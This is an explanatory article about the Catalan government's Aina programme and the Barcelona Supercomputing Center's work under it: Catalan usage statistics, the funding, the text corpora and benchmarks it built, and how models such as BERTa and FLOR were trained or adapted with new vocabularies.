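# The Aina project and its Catalan language models

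## What is the Aina project, and why did the Catalan government pay for language models?

Aina is a public programme that produces artificial intelligence resources for Catalan, a Romance language of Spain, Andorra, France and Italy. The Generalitat de Catalunya, the Catalan government, launched it in December 2020 and provides most of the money. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC, or BSC-CNS in its own publications) does the technical work. It collects Catalan text and speech, builds tests, trains language models and publishes the results, mostly under licences that let anyone reuse them. The programme's stated goal is to let Catalans take part in digital life in Catalan as fully as English speakers do in English.

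### Language models in brief

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict missing or following pieces of text. It contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network predicts a hidden piece of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. After enough repetitions, the weights capture much of the spelling, grammar and common knowledge in the training text. How well a model handles Catalan therefore depends heavily on how much Catalan text it was trained on.

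The pieces of text are called tokens, and are usually words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary. If developers built that list from English text, most common English words have their own token, but the tokenizer may have to split an ordinary Catalan word into three or four. The model does a round of computation for every token, so a language that needs more tokens per word is slower and more expensive to process.

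Networks work with numbers, so the model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of learned numbers, called an embedding. Tokens with similar uses end up with similar embeddings. Anyone who gives a model a new tokenizer also has to find embeddings for the new tokens.

BSC's first Catalan models were encoders, and its generative models came later. An encoder processes a whole text at once, and developers adapt it to tasks such as sorting complaints by subject or finding the names of people in a news story. A generative model writes text one token at a time, as chatbots do.

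### Catalan in the street and online

About 4.5 million people speak Catalan habitually, according to the chapter on Catalan by Melero, Calvo and colleagues in Rehm and Way's *European Language Equality* (2023). There are much better figures for Catalonia alone, from a survey that the government's language policy department and the statistics institute, Idescat, run every five years. The latest edition covered 8,682 people aged 15 or over between September 2023 and April 2024 (Departament de Política Lingüística i Idescat, *Enquesta d’usos lingüístics de la població 2023*, 2025).

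Catalan was the sole usual language of 32.6% of them, down from 36.1% in 2018. Spanish was the usual language of 46.5%, and another 9.4% named both, according to NPLD's summary, *Catalan gains more than 117,000 frequent speakers*. Catalan News, in *Barcelona area drives decline in Catalan use* (2025), called Catalan's share the lowest level of habitual use in at least two decades.

In Catalonia, 80.4% of people can speak Catalan and 93.4% understand it. The number who know the language rose by 267,600 in five years, but the population aged 15 or over grew by 398,500, so Catalan gained speakers and still lost share. Immigration accounts for much of this growth. People born abroad made up 9.3% of Catalonia's population in 2003 and 22.5% in 2023. The Departament de Política Lingüística and Idescat also report that almost everyone in Catalonia knows Spanish.

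Catalan has a stronger presence online than its everyday spoken use would suggest. Melero and colleagues rank the Catalan Wikipedia 20th in the world by number of articles, and estimate that 66% of websites offering services in Catalan-speaking territories use Catalan, up from 39% in 2002. Many commercial products, however, lacked Catalan. Only 30% of the 480 most popular brands in Catalonia had a Catalan website, and Instagram, Netflix, Spotify and TikTok had no Catalan version at the time. Voice assistants rarely included the language. Joan Abellà, who directs Accent Obert, a foundation that lobbies companies to add Catalan to their products, calls the combination of declining social use and digital opportunity a paradox in *Primer va ser el punt. Ara toca posar-hi l’accent* (Abellà, 2026).

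### The warning of "digital extinction"

Catalan politicians justified Aina with the phrase "digital extinction", which came from META-NET, a European network of language technology researchers. *At Least 21 European Languages in Danger of Digital Extinction* (Rehm and Uszkoreit, 2012) reported on the network's assessment of 30 of Europe's roughly 80 languages. Experts looked at automatic translation, speech, text analysis and the supply of language data, and judged digital support "non-existent" or "weak" at best for 21 of the 30. The study also counted languages with "fragmentary" support among those at high risk, so the total at risk was somewhat higher than 21. EITB's *Study reveals Basque language in danger of digital extinction* (2012) gives Basque as an example. When the Catalan government launched Aina, it named Catalan among the threatened languages.

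A decade later, in another chapter of *European Language Equality*, Giagkou, Lynn and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with a more mechanical method. They calculated what share of each type of resource in the European Language Grid, an online catalogue with more than 11,500 entries for tools and datasets, covered each language. Catalan had "fragmentary support", the band for languages with 3% to just under 10%. English was the only language with "good" support (30% or more), and French, German and Spanish had "moderate" support.

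Giagkou and colleagues place nearly all the other official EU languages in the same band as Catalan, including Polish, Dutch and Swedish, with Irish and Maltese below. By this measure, Catalan had about as much technology as many languages with a state of their own. The measure is crude because it counts catalogue entries without accounting for their quality or whether anyone uses them. It is also a share, so a language can gain plenty of new tools without moving up if other languages gain them as well. The measure supports the claim that Catalan was far behind English and clearly behind Spanish, but it is much weaker evidence that the language was about to vanish from computers.

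### The case for paying

The economic argument for public funding is that smaller languages are a worse investment for companies. A firm that wants to offer a voice assistant in another language has to gather recordings and text, train or adapt models, and test the result. Much of the cost is the same whether the language has four million speakers or four hundred million. Catalan speakers in Catalonia also know Spanish, so a company that leaves Catalan out can expect to keep most of them as customers. Melero and colleagues, four BSC researchers who include Aina's head, Marta Villegas, report that large technology companies tend to treat Spain as a single language market, and that small local firms offer Catalan less often than they might because of the initial investment.

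Public money is supposed to remove that barrier. If a government pays once for the data and the basic models and gives them away, each company only has to pay for adapting them. The project description in BSC-CNS's *AINA 2 PLURIANUAL* gives the aim as making Catalan profitable and attractive for local and global firms to include. BSC also hoped to strengthen Catalonia's own language technology companies in a world market that it expected to grow from $16.4 billion in 2020 to $59 billion in 2027.

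Within this plan, BSC gave data priority over models. In the project's own account of its work, *Building a Data Infrastructure for a Mid-Resource Language*, Gonzalez-Agirre, Marimon and colleagues (2024) write, "Technology advances rapidly, but data persists". A mid-resource language has a useful amount of digital text, but far less than English. They illustrate the shortage with a model of 1.3 billion weights, which was small for its time. By a common rule of thumb, it needs 26 billion tokens of training text, but the largest Catalan collection before theirs had 13 billion.

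Free data may be necessary to get Catalan included in language technology, but it may not be enough. Josep Maria Martorell, BSC's associate director, promised that once Aina was complete, no company, large or small, would have an excuse for omitting Catalan. Yet the European Commission's machine translation service, eTranslation, left Catalan out even after getting the free data it had asked for. Maite Melero, one of Aina's leaders, told Ara, in *European AI will not speak Catalan* (2026), that the people responsible for the service first asked for large collections of matching Catalan and English text. Aina compiled them and was then told that the obstacle was now political. eTranslation does handle some languages without official status in the EU, including Icelandic and Ukrainian, but those have the backing of a state. Melero has an interest in the matter, and a company looking for customers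 may behave differently from a public institution.

The next step in the argument is that once services work in Catalan, people will use them in Catalan, and the language will keep its place in their digital lives. This is an assumption about behaviour, and the evidence from face-to-face conversation is mixed. Ara's *Only 13% of Catalan speakers maintain Catalan* (2025) reports that seven in ten bilingual Catalan speakers switch to Spanish when they open a conversation in Catalan and get an answer in Spanish. People with that habit may well leave their phones in Spanish even when a Catalan setting is available.

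On the other hand, the seven in ten are reacting to a Spanish reply, and software that answers in Catalan would not give them one. The official survey offers some support for the idea that this would help. People use Catalan most intensively with town halls, the Generalitat and the police, which the Departament de Política Lingüística and Idescat connect with staff there being better able to offer it. So availability probably matters, but the survey findings don't show how much it matters with a chatbot, and software cannot change the migration and birth rates behind much of Catalan's falling share.

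### Founding, people and partners

Jordi Puigneró, the Catalan minister for digital policies, presented Aina to the press in December 2020 together with Martorell and Villegas, who then co-led BSC's data mining unit and ran the project. The name, which also contains "AI", honours Aina Moll, a philologist from Menorca who became the Generalitat's first director general of language policy in 1980. Moll was responsible for the 1982 campaign in which a cartoon girl called Norma encouraged people to use Catalan in public again after the Franco dictatorship.

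Puigneró justified the project by arguing that Catalan has no state to protect it. El Nacional reported the minister as saying that, thanks to Aina, one was more likely to hear Catalan from Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, than in Spain's Congress or Supreme Court. BSC-CNS's launch note, *Neix ‘AINA’, el projecte del Govern per garantir el català*, added that American defence research money had paid for the English resources that Google, Apple and Microsoft built on, because creating them would have been too expensive for a single company.

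Before Aina began, the Spanish government's plan for language technologies had already funded BSC's first Catalan text collection, which contained 1.77 billion words. The Spanish state also helps finance BSC itself, along with the Generalitat and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya.

The Generalitat has continued to promote and fund the programme, later through a digital policies secretariat in its business and labour department, while Villegas's group at BSC develops the resources. In 2023 the Generalitat signed a memorandum with the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators and organises the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. They agreed to form the core of an "AINA Alliance", open to other languages at a similar disadvantage, and to promote Aina's tools abroad, raise awareness of them and share lessons. The agreement gave Aina an introduction to large companies but did not commit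 any of them to adding Catalan.

### How much money?

Published budgets for Aina differ considerably, mostly because some are plans and some are grants. The €13.5 million in the launch note was a plan that depended on NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. BSC initially received €250,000. The large grant came about two years later, when BSC-CNS announced in *El BSC rebrà 12 milions de la Generalitat* that it would get €3 million a year until 2026.

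| Sum | Period | Source of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| €13.5 million | 2020–2024 | EU recovery funds, if approved | Plan |
| €250,000 | From launch | Generalitat | Awarded |
| €12 million | Four years to 2026 | Generalitat | Awarded |
| €3 million | Approved in late 2022 | Spanish government | Awarded |
| €15 million | Five years from 2022 | Generalitat | Total reported by the project |

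The last figure is from Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, who describe Aina as a five-year project that started in 2022 with €15 million from the Catalan government. They presumably leave out the small starting grant of 2020. Their total could combine the Generalitat's €12 million with the Spanish government's €3 million, in which case they credit the wrong government with a fifth of the money. Alternatively, the Generalitat may also have paid €3 million for 2022, before the four-year grant began. The second explanation fits their wording better, but the 2022 payment is a guess.

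It is unclear what will replace the grant when it runs out at the end of 2026. The programme was still active that November, when the technology centre Eurecat was advertising a second hackathon in *Aina Hack 2026* (Eurecat, 2026). Public funding in related areas has also grown. The National Pact for Language, a 2025 agreement on language policy up to 2030, commits the Generalitat to at least €200 million a year, according to NPLD's *Catalonia’s New Language Pact Sets Roadmap for Catalan’s Future*. The language policy minister's proposed budget for 2026 was €126 million, more than double the last approved one, and Ebre Digital lists AI and language technology among the budget's priorities. The Generalitat de Catalunya's *Acords del Govern* (2025) also record €57.2 million for BSC's general needs, and Ara's *The Government approves injecting 14 million euros for the BSC* (2026) describes a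 further €14 million for a facility that gives researchers and companies computing power for AI. These sums are for language policy in general or for BSC's wider work, so they do not show what Aina itself will receive from 2027.

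## Where did the Catalan text and tests come from, and did they help?

When the Catalan government launched Aina, BSC had already built a collection of Catalan text called CaText. Its researchers wanted to know whether Catalan needed its own language model. It might not, because Google and Facebook had published free multilingual models that included Catalan. Those models had also learned from far more text in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, which are similar enough to Catalan for much of that knowledge to carry over. In *Are Multilingual Models the Best Choice for Moderately Under-Resourced Languages?*, Armengol-Estapé, Carrino and colleagues (2021) investigated the question by training a Catalan model on CaText and creating tests to evaluate it.

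### CaText

CaText combines eight sources. Five already existed: the Catalan government's official gazette, film subtitles, the Catalan Wikipedia, and two collections of web pages called OSCAR and CaWaC. BSC gathered the other three with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. One crawler visited the 500 most popular sites under .cat and .ad (the Catalan and Andorran domains), another covered the Catalan government's website, and a third collected 220,000 stories from the Catalan News Agency, ACN.

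Raw web text is full of menus, copyright notices, garbled characters and passages in other languages. BSC wrote a program, CorpusCleaner, to clean it in stages. The program first repairs damaged characters and strips out formatting code. A fast language detector then discards documents that clearly contain no Catalan, and a slower, more accurate one checks the rest. Next, rules remove text that doesn't look like natural writing, such as text with very uneven sentence lengths, which often comes from a badly converted PDF. Finally, the program finds duplicate documents by looking for repeated sequences of words, and removes sentences that turn up too often across the collection.

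The eight sources originally contained 4.7 billion words. Filtering left 2.19 billion, and removing duplicates left 1.77 billion. Most of the loss was in crawled pages. The text from the government website shrank from 303 million words to 39 million, while 93% of the words in the ACN stories remained.

### BERTa against the multilingual models

BERTa is an encoder with 110 million weights that follows the design of Facebook's RoBERTa. BSC trained it from scratch on CaText in 48 hours, using 16 Nvidia V100 graphics processors. Its vocabulary of 52,000 tokens also came from CaText, so it splits Catalan text into fewer tokens than multilingual models do. An average sentence takes 33.9 tokens in BERTa, 41.1 in Google's mBERT and 38.6 in Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa. For example, BERTa has a single token for *lamentablement* ("unfortunately"), which mBERT splits into three.

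The researchers adapted each model to the same tasks with the same settings. They also included WikiBERT-ca, a Catalan model trained only on Wikipedia. All scores below are out of 100. F1 penalizes both wrong answers and missed ones, and for questions it gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the right one.

| Task (measure) | BERTa | BERTa, retrained without test sentences | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | WikiBERT-ca |
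|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names (F1) | 88.13 | 89.10 | 86.38 | 87.66 | 77.66 |
| Parts of speech (F1) | 98.97 | 98.94 | 98.82 | 98.89 | 97.60 |
| Sentence similarity (correlation with human ratings) | 79.73 | 81.13 | 76.34 | 75.40 | 77.18 |
| Sorting news by subject (accuracy) | 74.16 | 73.84 | 70.56 | 71.68 | 73.22 |
| Questions on Catalan Wikipedia, ViquiQuAD (F1) | 86.97 | 86.50 | 86.97 | 85.50 | 85.45 |
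| Translated questions, XQuAD-ca (F1) | 68.89 | 68.61 | 67.15 | 67.10 | 65.21 |

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues conclude that BERTa beat the multilingual models on every task, which is slightly too strong because it tied with mBERT on ViquiQuAD. BERTa had an advantage there because some test material came from Wikipedia and ACN, which are also in CaText, and it had seen 57,187 of the relevant sentences during training. When the team removed those sentences and retrained BERTa, mBERT scored half a point higher. That comparison is also imperfect, because mBERT had trained on the Catalan Wikipedia too.

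The retrained model also gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. The removed sentences made up only 0.078% of the collection and had nothing to do with the test on names, yet the score for names rose by almost a point. The score for sentence similarity rose by 1.4 points, although removing those sentences should have made that test harder. So BERTa's lead of half a point over XLM-RoBERTa on names is weak evidence, and the differences on parts of speech are negligible. The news result is the most convincing, since BERTa led both multilingual models by more than two points on a test of 13,786 articles. Its lead on sentence similarity is larger, but that test has only 500 pairs.

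The team attributes BERTa's better scores to careful cleaning of its training text, noting that XLM-RoBERTa was trained on about as much Catalan text as CaText contains and still scored lower. But XLM-RoBERTa also uses the same weights for many languages, and its vocabulary suits Catalan less well. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show how much the cleaning contributed. The team proposed separate experiments on the size, cleanliness and variety of the text.

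In 2021, these scores were a reasonable argument for collecting more Catalan text. They are now out of date, because the multilingual models in the comparison are from 2018 and 2019 and BSC has since released a newer encoder, RoBERTa-ca.

### The CLUB benchmark

The tests became the Catalan Language Understanding Benchmark, or CLUB, modelled on GLUE, a standard set of English tests. The tests on names and parts of speech use AnCora, a collection of mostly news text that the University of Barcelona had already annotated. For the test on sorting news, BSC used the subject categories that ACN had given its own articles.

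For the other tests, BSC hired native speakers who were translators, editors, philologists or linguists. For ViquiQuAD, they wrote 15,153 questions about passages from 597 Wikipedia articles, all originally written in Catalan. A model could copy each answer directly from the passage. For sentence similarity, four people rated 3,073 pairs of sentences from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). The team threw out ratings more than one point from the average and averaged the rest.

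*The Catalan Language CLUB* (Rodriguez-Penagos, Armentano-Oller and colleagues, 2021) added a test of textual entailment, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the statement that the Port of Barcelona gained 30% in the first half of 2016 implies that the port's activity increased, and contradicts a sentence calling the start of 2016 bad for the port. BERTa got 79.12% right. When the team had 600 pairs annotated a second time, the annotators agreed on 83.57% of them, so the model was already fairly close to the level at which people disagree about the right answer. The team also retested BERTa with a longer maximum input, and its score for names rose to 89.63, which again shows how easily these scores change.

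CLUB kept growing, and Projecte AINA's *Data statement* lists a merged question set, CatalanQA, which adds 6,282 questions about news stories, and MASSIVE, a multilingual collection of requests to voice assistants. Much of the benchmark is still news and Wikipedia text, so it is a limited test of how well a model handles slang or dialect. It was also designed for encoders, and BSC and its partners later built IberoBench for generative models.

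### CATalog

Generative models need far more text than BERTa did. CATalog, which BSC released in 2024, contains 17.4 billion words, about 2.7 times as many as the 6.5 billion in the largest earlier Catalan collection. The published token counts, 23 billion for CATalog and 13 billion for the older collection, are not comparable because they work out at 1.3 and 2 tokens per word, respectively.

The older collection is the Catalan part of mC4, a multilingual set of web pages, and it is also CATalog's largest ingredient. The word counts in Projecte AINA's *CATalog* add up as follows:

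| Kind of source | Words (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls, including mC4 | 14,503 | 83.1% |
| Racó Català, forums and articles | 1,701 | 9.7% |
| Wikipedia, doctoral theses and books | 595 | 3.4% |
| Other news and media | 454 | 2.6% |
| Parliaments and official bulletins | 197 | 1.1% |

CaText's filters either kept a document or deleted it. Because Catalan text was so scarce, BSC later chose to keep most documents and give each a quality score, so that users could decide how strict to be. Its new program, CURATE, keeps documents in which at least half of the characters belong to Catalan text, removes exact copies, and scores the rest from 0 to 1. Eight sets of rules check for problems such as very short texts, repeated sentences, too much punctuation or a lack of common function words.

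CURATE scores sentences and paragraphs, then combines the results into a document score using geometric means. A single low score reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. The team chose simple rules over a trained quality model because a trained model might introduce its own biases, for instance against informal writing.

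BSC compared the scores with human judgements of the same texts and found a moderate correlation, so they are a rough guide. They have still been useful. For Salamandra, a later family of multilingual models, BSC dropped every document that scored below 0.8, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). BSC also used part of CATalog to train the generative model FLOR-6.3B.

CATalog's word count probably overstates how much distinct text it has. Most of the web collections come from Common Crawl, a public archive that revisits the same sites, and a search for exact copies would miss pages that changed slightly between visits. CATalog's dialect coverage is also weak. BSC included text from the Valencian parliament and official bulletin, the University of Alicante's bulletin and the Balearic broadcaster IB3, but together these supply less than 1% of the words. The crawls contain some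 Valencian and Balearic text too, though Projecte AINA acknowledges that the collection is mainly in Central Catalan, the variety spoken around Barcelona.

### Supply lines meant to last

A collection like this goes out of date, so BSC also built programs that fetch new material regularly. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues describe four of them and give figures from 2023.

The Catalan parliament publishes videos and transcripts of its sessions, and it gave Aina early access to a data service that lists every speech with its speaker and start and end times. BSC's program matches the transcript to the audio, cuts the recording into segments of 5 to 20 seconds and scores how well the words match the sound. The program had downloaded 317 sessions from 2008 to 2023, totalling 1,061 hours, and BSC planned to run it every quarter. Members of parliament come from all over Catalonia, so the recordings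 include several regional accents.

To collect YouTube videos, BSC adapted a tool from Softcatalà, a volunteer group that produces Catalan software. The tool takes a channel name or search term and downloads only videos with open licences. The team started with subtitled videos, because subtitles provide a ready-made transcript, and obtained 1,563 hours from 1,163 videos. That is a useful amount for Catalan, but OpenAI trained Whisper, its multilingual speech recogniser, on more than 600,000 hours.

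The official gazette is the easiest source to automate. The government updates its list of publications on the first of each month, and BSC's program runs on the sixth. By October 2023 the program had extracted over 71 million Catalan words and 54 million Spanish words. The fourth program extracts clean text from Wikipedia, including lists and formulas that an earlier tool handled badly, and had produced 267 million words.

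The gazette, Wikipedia and the parliament's transcripts make up only about 2% of CATalog, so they can't provide as much text as a large model needs. They are better suited to keeping the collection current and adding carefully written material, and the parliament and YouTube recordings are more useful as speech data.

### Text from organisations

BSC also asks organisations for text they already have. The most important donation came from Racó Català, a news site with busy discussion forums. The forums alone provide 1.34 billion words, nearly half of the CATalog text that did not come from web crawls. According to Generalitat de Catalunya's *Els fòrums de Racó Català, base de dades clau*, the posts also supplied the informal Catalan that was missing, since donors such as ACN and the publisher Enciclopèdia Catalana had provided formal, standard Catalan. To protect the people who wrote the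 posts, the team deleted their usernames and contact details, and replaced any username inside a message with a random personal name so that the text still read naturally.

*Compromís de cessió de continguts*, an agreement from November 2025, sets out the terms on which Fundació Jaume Bofill, an education foundation in Barcelona, gives BSC content for Aina and for ALIA, the Spanish government's language model programme. The foundation receives no payment, guarantees that it holds the rights, and takes responsibility if anyone complains. BSC may train models on the content and publish it under CC BY, a licence that allows any reuse with attribution. The agreement lasts up to five years, and the parties can renew it for five more. BSC has to ask before using the content in other projects or passing it to third parties. The condition on third parties has limited effect once BSC publishes content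 under CC BY, since anyone can then copy it.

Voices and faces are personal data, so recordings have a separate agreement, Fundació Jaume Bofill's *Compromís de cessió de continguts de veu i/o imatge* (2025). Under it, the foundation must have the consent of the people recorded, and the parties agree not to build profiles of individuals. The Parla'm campaign also collects text and audio in bulk from organisations and passes them to BSC. Its guide, *Parla'm guia de grans aportacions*, promises large donors public thanks.

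### Translating tests or writing new ones

Researchers compare models on a few well-known multilingual test sets, which leaves out languages those sets don't cover. BSC therefore paid professionals to translate six of these test sets into Catalan, including XNLI, which tests entailment; COPA, which tests everyday reasoning about causes; and PAWS-X, which tests whether a model can tell if two similar sentences mean the same thing. The translators adapted names, dates and units, and took care not to give away answers through wording or length. Many of the versions in other languages were machine translations, so the Catalan ones are sometimes better.

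For other tasks, translation would have produced stilted or foreign-sounding Catalan. Insults and conversations, for instance, depend on local habits of speech. BSC created new datasets for these tasks, including CoQCat, which has 89,364 question-and-answer pairs about 6,000 passages from news, literature, Wikipedia biographies and other sources. The *Dataset Card for CoQCat* explains that M47 Labs, a company that won a public tender, had its annotators work in pairs. One asked questions about a passage, and the other answered and marked the words that supported each answer.

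One passage is about a man in his forties struggling through a gym class. The first question is whether he is happy with what he's doing, and the next is just "Sua?" ("Is he sweating?"). Catalan can leave out the subject, so a model needs the earlier conversation to identify who the question refers to. English requires a pronoun, which a translator could easily carry over into Catalan, where it would sound odd. BSC also put short stories and film plots only in the final test, so that it would include some kinds of text the models had not been trained on.

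InToxiCat is a set of 29,809 forum sentences that two annotators labeled as abusive or not. They agreed on 88.9% of them, and a third person decided the rest.

### From annotations to instructions

Most of these sets suit encoders, which learn to attach labels. To learn to follow requests, a generative model needs examples of requests and answers, so BSC converted its existing annotations into that form. Staff wrote templates, and a program filled them in. A pair of sentences with the same meaning became an instruction to rewrite the first without changing its meaning, with the second as the answer. Text with labelled names became a request to list the names. The resulting dataset, InstruCAT, has about 219,000 instructions according to Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, or 216,826 according to Projecte AINA's *Dataset Card for Instrucat*. The team trained an instruction-following version of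 FLOR on all but the test portions.

This was a cheap way to get a large amount of instruction data from real Catalan text, but the range of requests is narrow. Finding names accounts for 27% of the instructions, and paraphrasing, sorting texts and detecting abuse account for another 45%. The program used only the opening questions from CoQCat's conversations. InstruCAT therefore trains a model mostly on tasks a company might automate, and very little on giving advice, writing letters or keeping up a conversation.

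### Copyright, licences and a deleted dataset

Copyright was a constant problem. For caBreu, a set of 3,000 news articles with summaries written by people, only three outlets gave permission: ACN, VilaWeb and Nació Digital.

Licences also limit what others can do with the results, although the programme is meant to make Catalan cheap for businesses to adopt. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues write that all their datasets have licences friendly to commercial use, but the published pages for CoQCat and InstruCAT show CC BY-NC-ND, which forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. CATalog as a whole has the same licence, because BSC applies the strictest terms of any source to the entire collection. Those terms come from Nació Digital, which supplied 1.2% of the words. Each document's source is marked, so a company could leave out Nació Digital's text, but it would have to check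 the terms of the other sources itself.

Getting the translated tests into the international collections was harder than the team expected. Most of the original creators welcomed the idea, but some had changed their email addresses or couldn't find time, and the PAWS-X team never replied. Google added Catalan to its Translated Wikipedia Biographies, a dataset for studying translation errors, but later removed the whole dataset without notice. The Catalan translation survived because BSC's copy included the English sentences. The team now advises others in its position to keep complete copies in their own public repositories, even though researchers are less likely to find them there.

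## How were existing models taught Catalan?

BSC trained BERTa from scratch, but doing the same for a generative model would have taken far more text and computing time. By 2023 several organisations had published free generative models already trained on billions of tokens, mostly in other languages. BSC decided to train some of them further in Catalan.

The simplest way to teach an existing model Catalan is continued pre-training, in which the model keeps its tokenizer and trains on new text. But with an English tokenizer, Catalan takes more computation to process, during both training and use. Vocabulary adaptation replaces the tokenizer as well. BSC used it for Ǎguila-7B, the FLOR models and, later, the encoder RoBERTa-ca.

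### Replacing the vocabulary

Da Dalt, Llop and colleagues (2024), in *FLOR*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Train a new tokenizer on text in the target languages. BSC used byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (roughly, letters), finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full, in this case at 50,257 tokens.
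2. Copy the old embedding of every token that is in both vocabularies.
3. Give each remaining token the average of all the old embeddings.
4. Train all the model's weights on the new text.

The rest of the network starts with its old weights, so the model doesn't have to learn from nothing how sentences work.

In the fourth step, thousands of untrained embeddings could destabilize the rest of the network. BSC tested this on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, comparing training the whole network at once with training only the embeddings, and with starting from the embeddings and gradually including the other layers. Training the whole network at once caused no instability and gave the lowest error on text the model had not seen.

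The third step is crude, because all the new tokens start with the same embedding and the model treats them alike until training separates them. An alternative is to build each new embedding from the pieces into which the old tokenizer would have split the word. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 ways of setting new embeddings while adapting an Nvidia model to Hindi, and found that building them from pieces worked better than averaging the whole vocabulary. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) dates a version of this idea to 2022, so BSC could have tried it. The Hindi result doesn't show how much FLOR would have gained, since long training can make up for a poor start.

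### What a new tokenizer saves

The reduction in tokens depends on the original model. The tokenizer of Cerebras-GPT, an English model from the American chip company Cerebras, uses an average of 2.19 tokens per Catalan word. BSC's tokenizer uses 1.53, which is 30% fewer. The model's input can therefore hold longer Catalan texts, with about 1,310 words fitting into 2,000 tokens instead of 910. English text takes more tokens with the new tokenizer, at 1.64 per word instead of 1.41.

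BLOOM, a model from the international research group BigScience, covers 46 languages, including Catalan, and has a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens. It needs only 1.42 tokens for a Catalan word, so BSC's smaller vocabulary actually made Catalan text about 8% longer in tokens. What BSC gained was a smaller model. In BLOOM-1.7B, each embedding contains 2,048 numbers, and cutting the vocabulary to 50,257 tokens removes 200,423 embeddings:

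200,423 × 2,048 ≈ 0.41 billion weights

Discarding tokens shrinks the model from 1.72 billion weights to 1.31 billion, a cut of 24%. The discarded tokens include Chinese characters and fragments of Arabic words, which a Catalan service rarely needs.

### Ǎguila-7B

BSC applied the method to a larger model first. Projecte Aina (2023) created the online repository for Ǎguila-7B on 5 July 2023. The model is based on Falcon-7B, a mainly English model with about 7 billion weights from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. BSC replaced its tokenizer, adjusted the embeddings and trained it on 26 billion tokens of Catalan, Spanish and English. The training took 320 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

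The model card, Projecte Aina's *Ǎguila-7B*, gives only one score, a perplexity of 8.59. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and 8.59 corresponds to choosing between eight or nine equally likely tokens. The score is hard to interpret because the card doesn't identify the test text. It is also hard to compare with other models' perplexities, because some tokenizers split words into shorter fragments than others, and a short fragment is usually easier to predict than a whole word. The score is therefore not enough to tell whether Ǎguila was better at Catalan than Falcon, or how well it answered questions. BSC has since stopped supporting the model and directs users to its newer ones.

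### The FLOR experiment

Da Dalt and colleagues, who included a researcher from Cerebras, tested the method much more thoroughly. They wanted to make the best Catalan model they could with about 1.3 billion weights. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of that size needs 26 billion tokens. They used the same collection as for Ǎguila.

That collection was 42.1% Catalan, 41.3% Spanish and 16.6% English. The team included Spanish because it is similar to Catalan and Catalan society is bilingual. The English text, all from Wikipedia, was meant to keep the models from losing their ability in that language. There wasn't enough Catalan for an even split with Spanish, so the team repeated the Catalan Wikipedia 3.5 times and most other Catalan sources 2.1 times. Dividing each source's token count by its repetitions reduces the nearly 11 billion Catalan tokens to about 5 billion distinct ones, most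 of them from mC4.

Using the Cerebras-GPT design, the team trained one model from scratch, continued pre-training the published English model, and applied vocabulary adaptation to another copy of that English model. Continued pre-training kept the old tokenizer, which split the same text into 38 billion tokens, so it took almost 50% more computation than the other two methods. The team then used vocabulary adaptation to turn BLOOM-1.1B into FLOR-760M and BLOOM-1.7B into FLOR-1.3B.

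The table's second to fourth score columns show the three ways of using the Cerebras-GPT design. Every test question came with five solved examples. BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 100, measure how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation.

| Test | Cerebras-GPT, unchanged | From scratch | Continued pre-training | Vocabulary adaptation | BLOOM-1.1B, unchanged | FLOR-760M | FLOR-1.3B |
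|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatalanQA (F1) | 10.9 | 13.6 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 54.3 |
| CoQCat (F1) | 14.1 | 18.9 | 31.9 | 39.5 | 34.6 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Causes, COPA in Catalan (chance: 50) | 51.4 | 61.4 | 61.6 | 66.4 | 62.8 | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| Entailment, XNLI in Catalan (chance: 33) | 36.8 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 46.9 | 49.2 |
| Paraphrases, PAWS-X in Catalan (chance: 50) | 52.4 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 55.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
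| English to Catalan (BLEU) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 26.0 | 29.3 |
| Spanish to Catalan (BLEU) | 1.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| Questions in English, XQuAD (F1) | 36.0 | 4.2 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 40.2 | 44.1 |
| Entailment, XNLI in English (chance: 33) | 47.3 | 38.4 | 41.5 | 43.4 | 49.4 | 46.1 | 47.5 |

The model trained from scratch barely learned to answer questions or translate. Both adapted versions of Cerebras-GPT did far better, although the original had never trained on Catalan. One sentence in the paper mistakenly puts the from-scratch model ahead on nearly everything, but the paper's scores and conclusions clearly show the opposite. Vocabulary adaptation beat continued pre-training in 24 of 26 comparisons, despite using less computation.

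The gains were uneven. All the models scored close to chance on PAWS-X, so that test doesn't show which is better. FLOR-760M was slightly worse than BLOOM-1.1B at entailment in Catalan and only half a point better at translating from Spanish into Catalan. Cerebras-GPT with the new vocabulary was better at that translation than either FLOR model.

On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, FLOR-760M scored 41.0% in Catalan and BLOOM-1.1B scored 39.9%. This 1.1-point gap is too small to mean much. The Catalan scores reported for GPT-Neo, an English model in the same comparison, differ by 4.2 points, with 35.4% in the paper and 39.6% on Projecte Aina's *FLOR-1.3B* model card.

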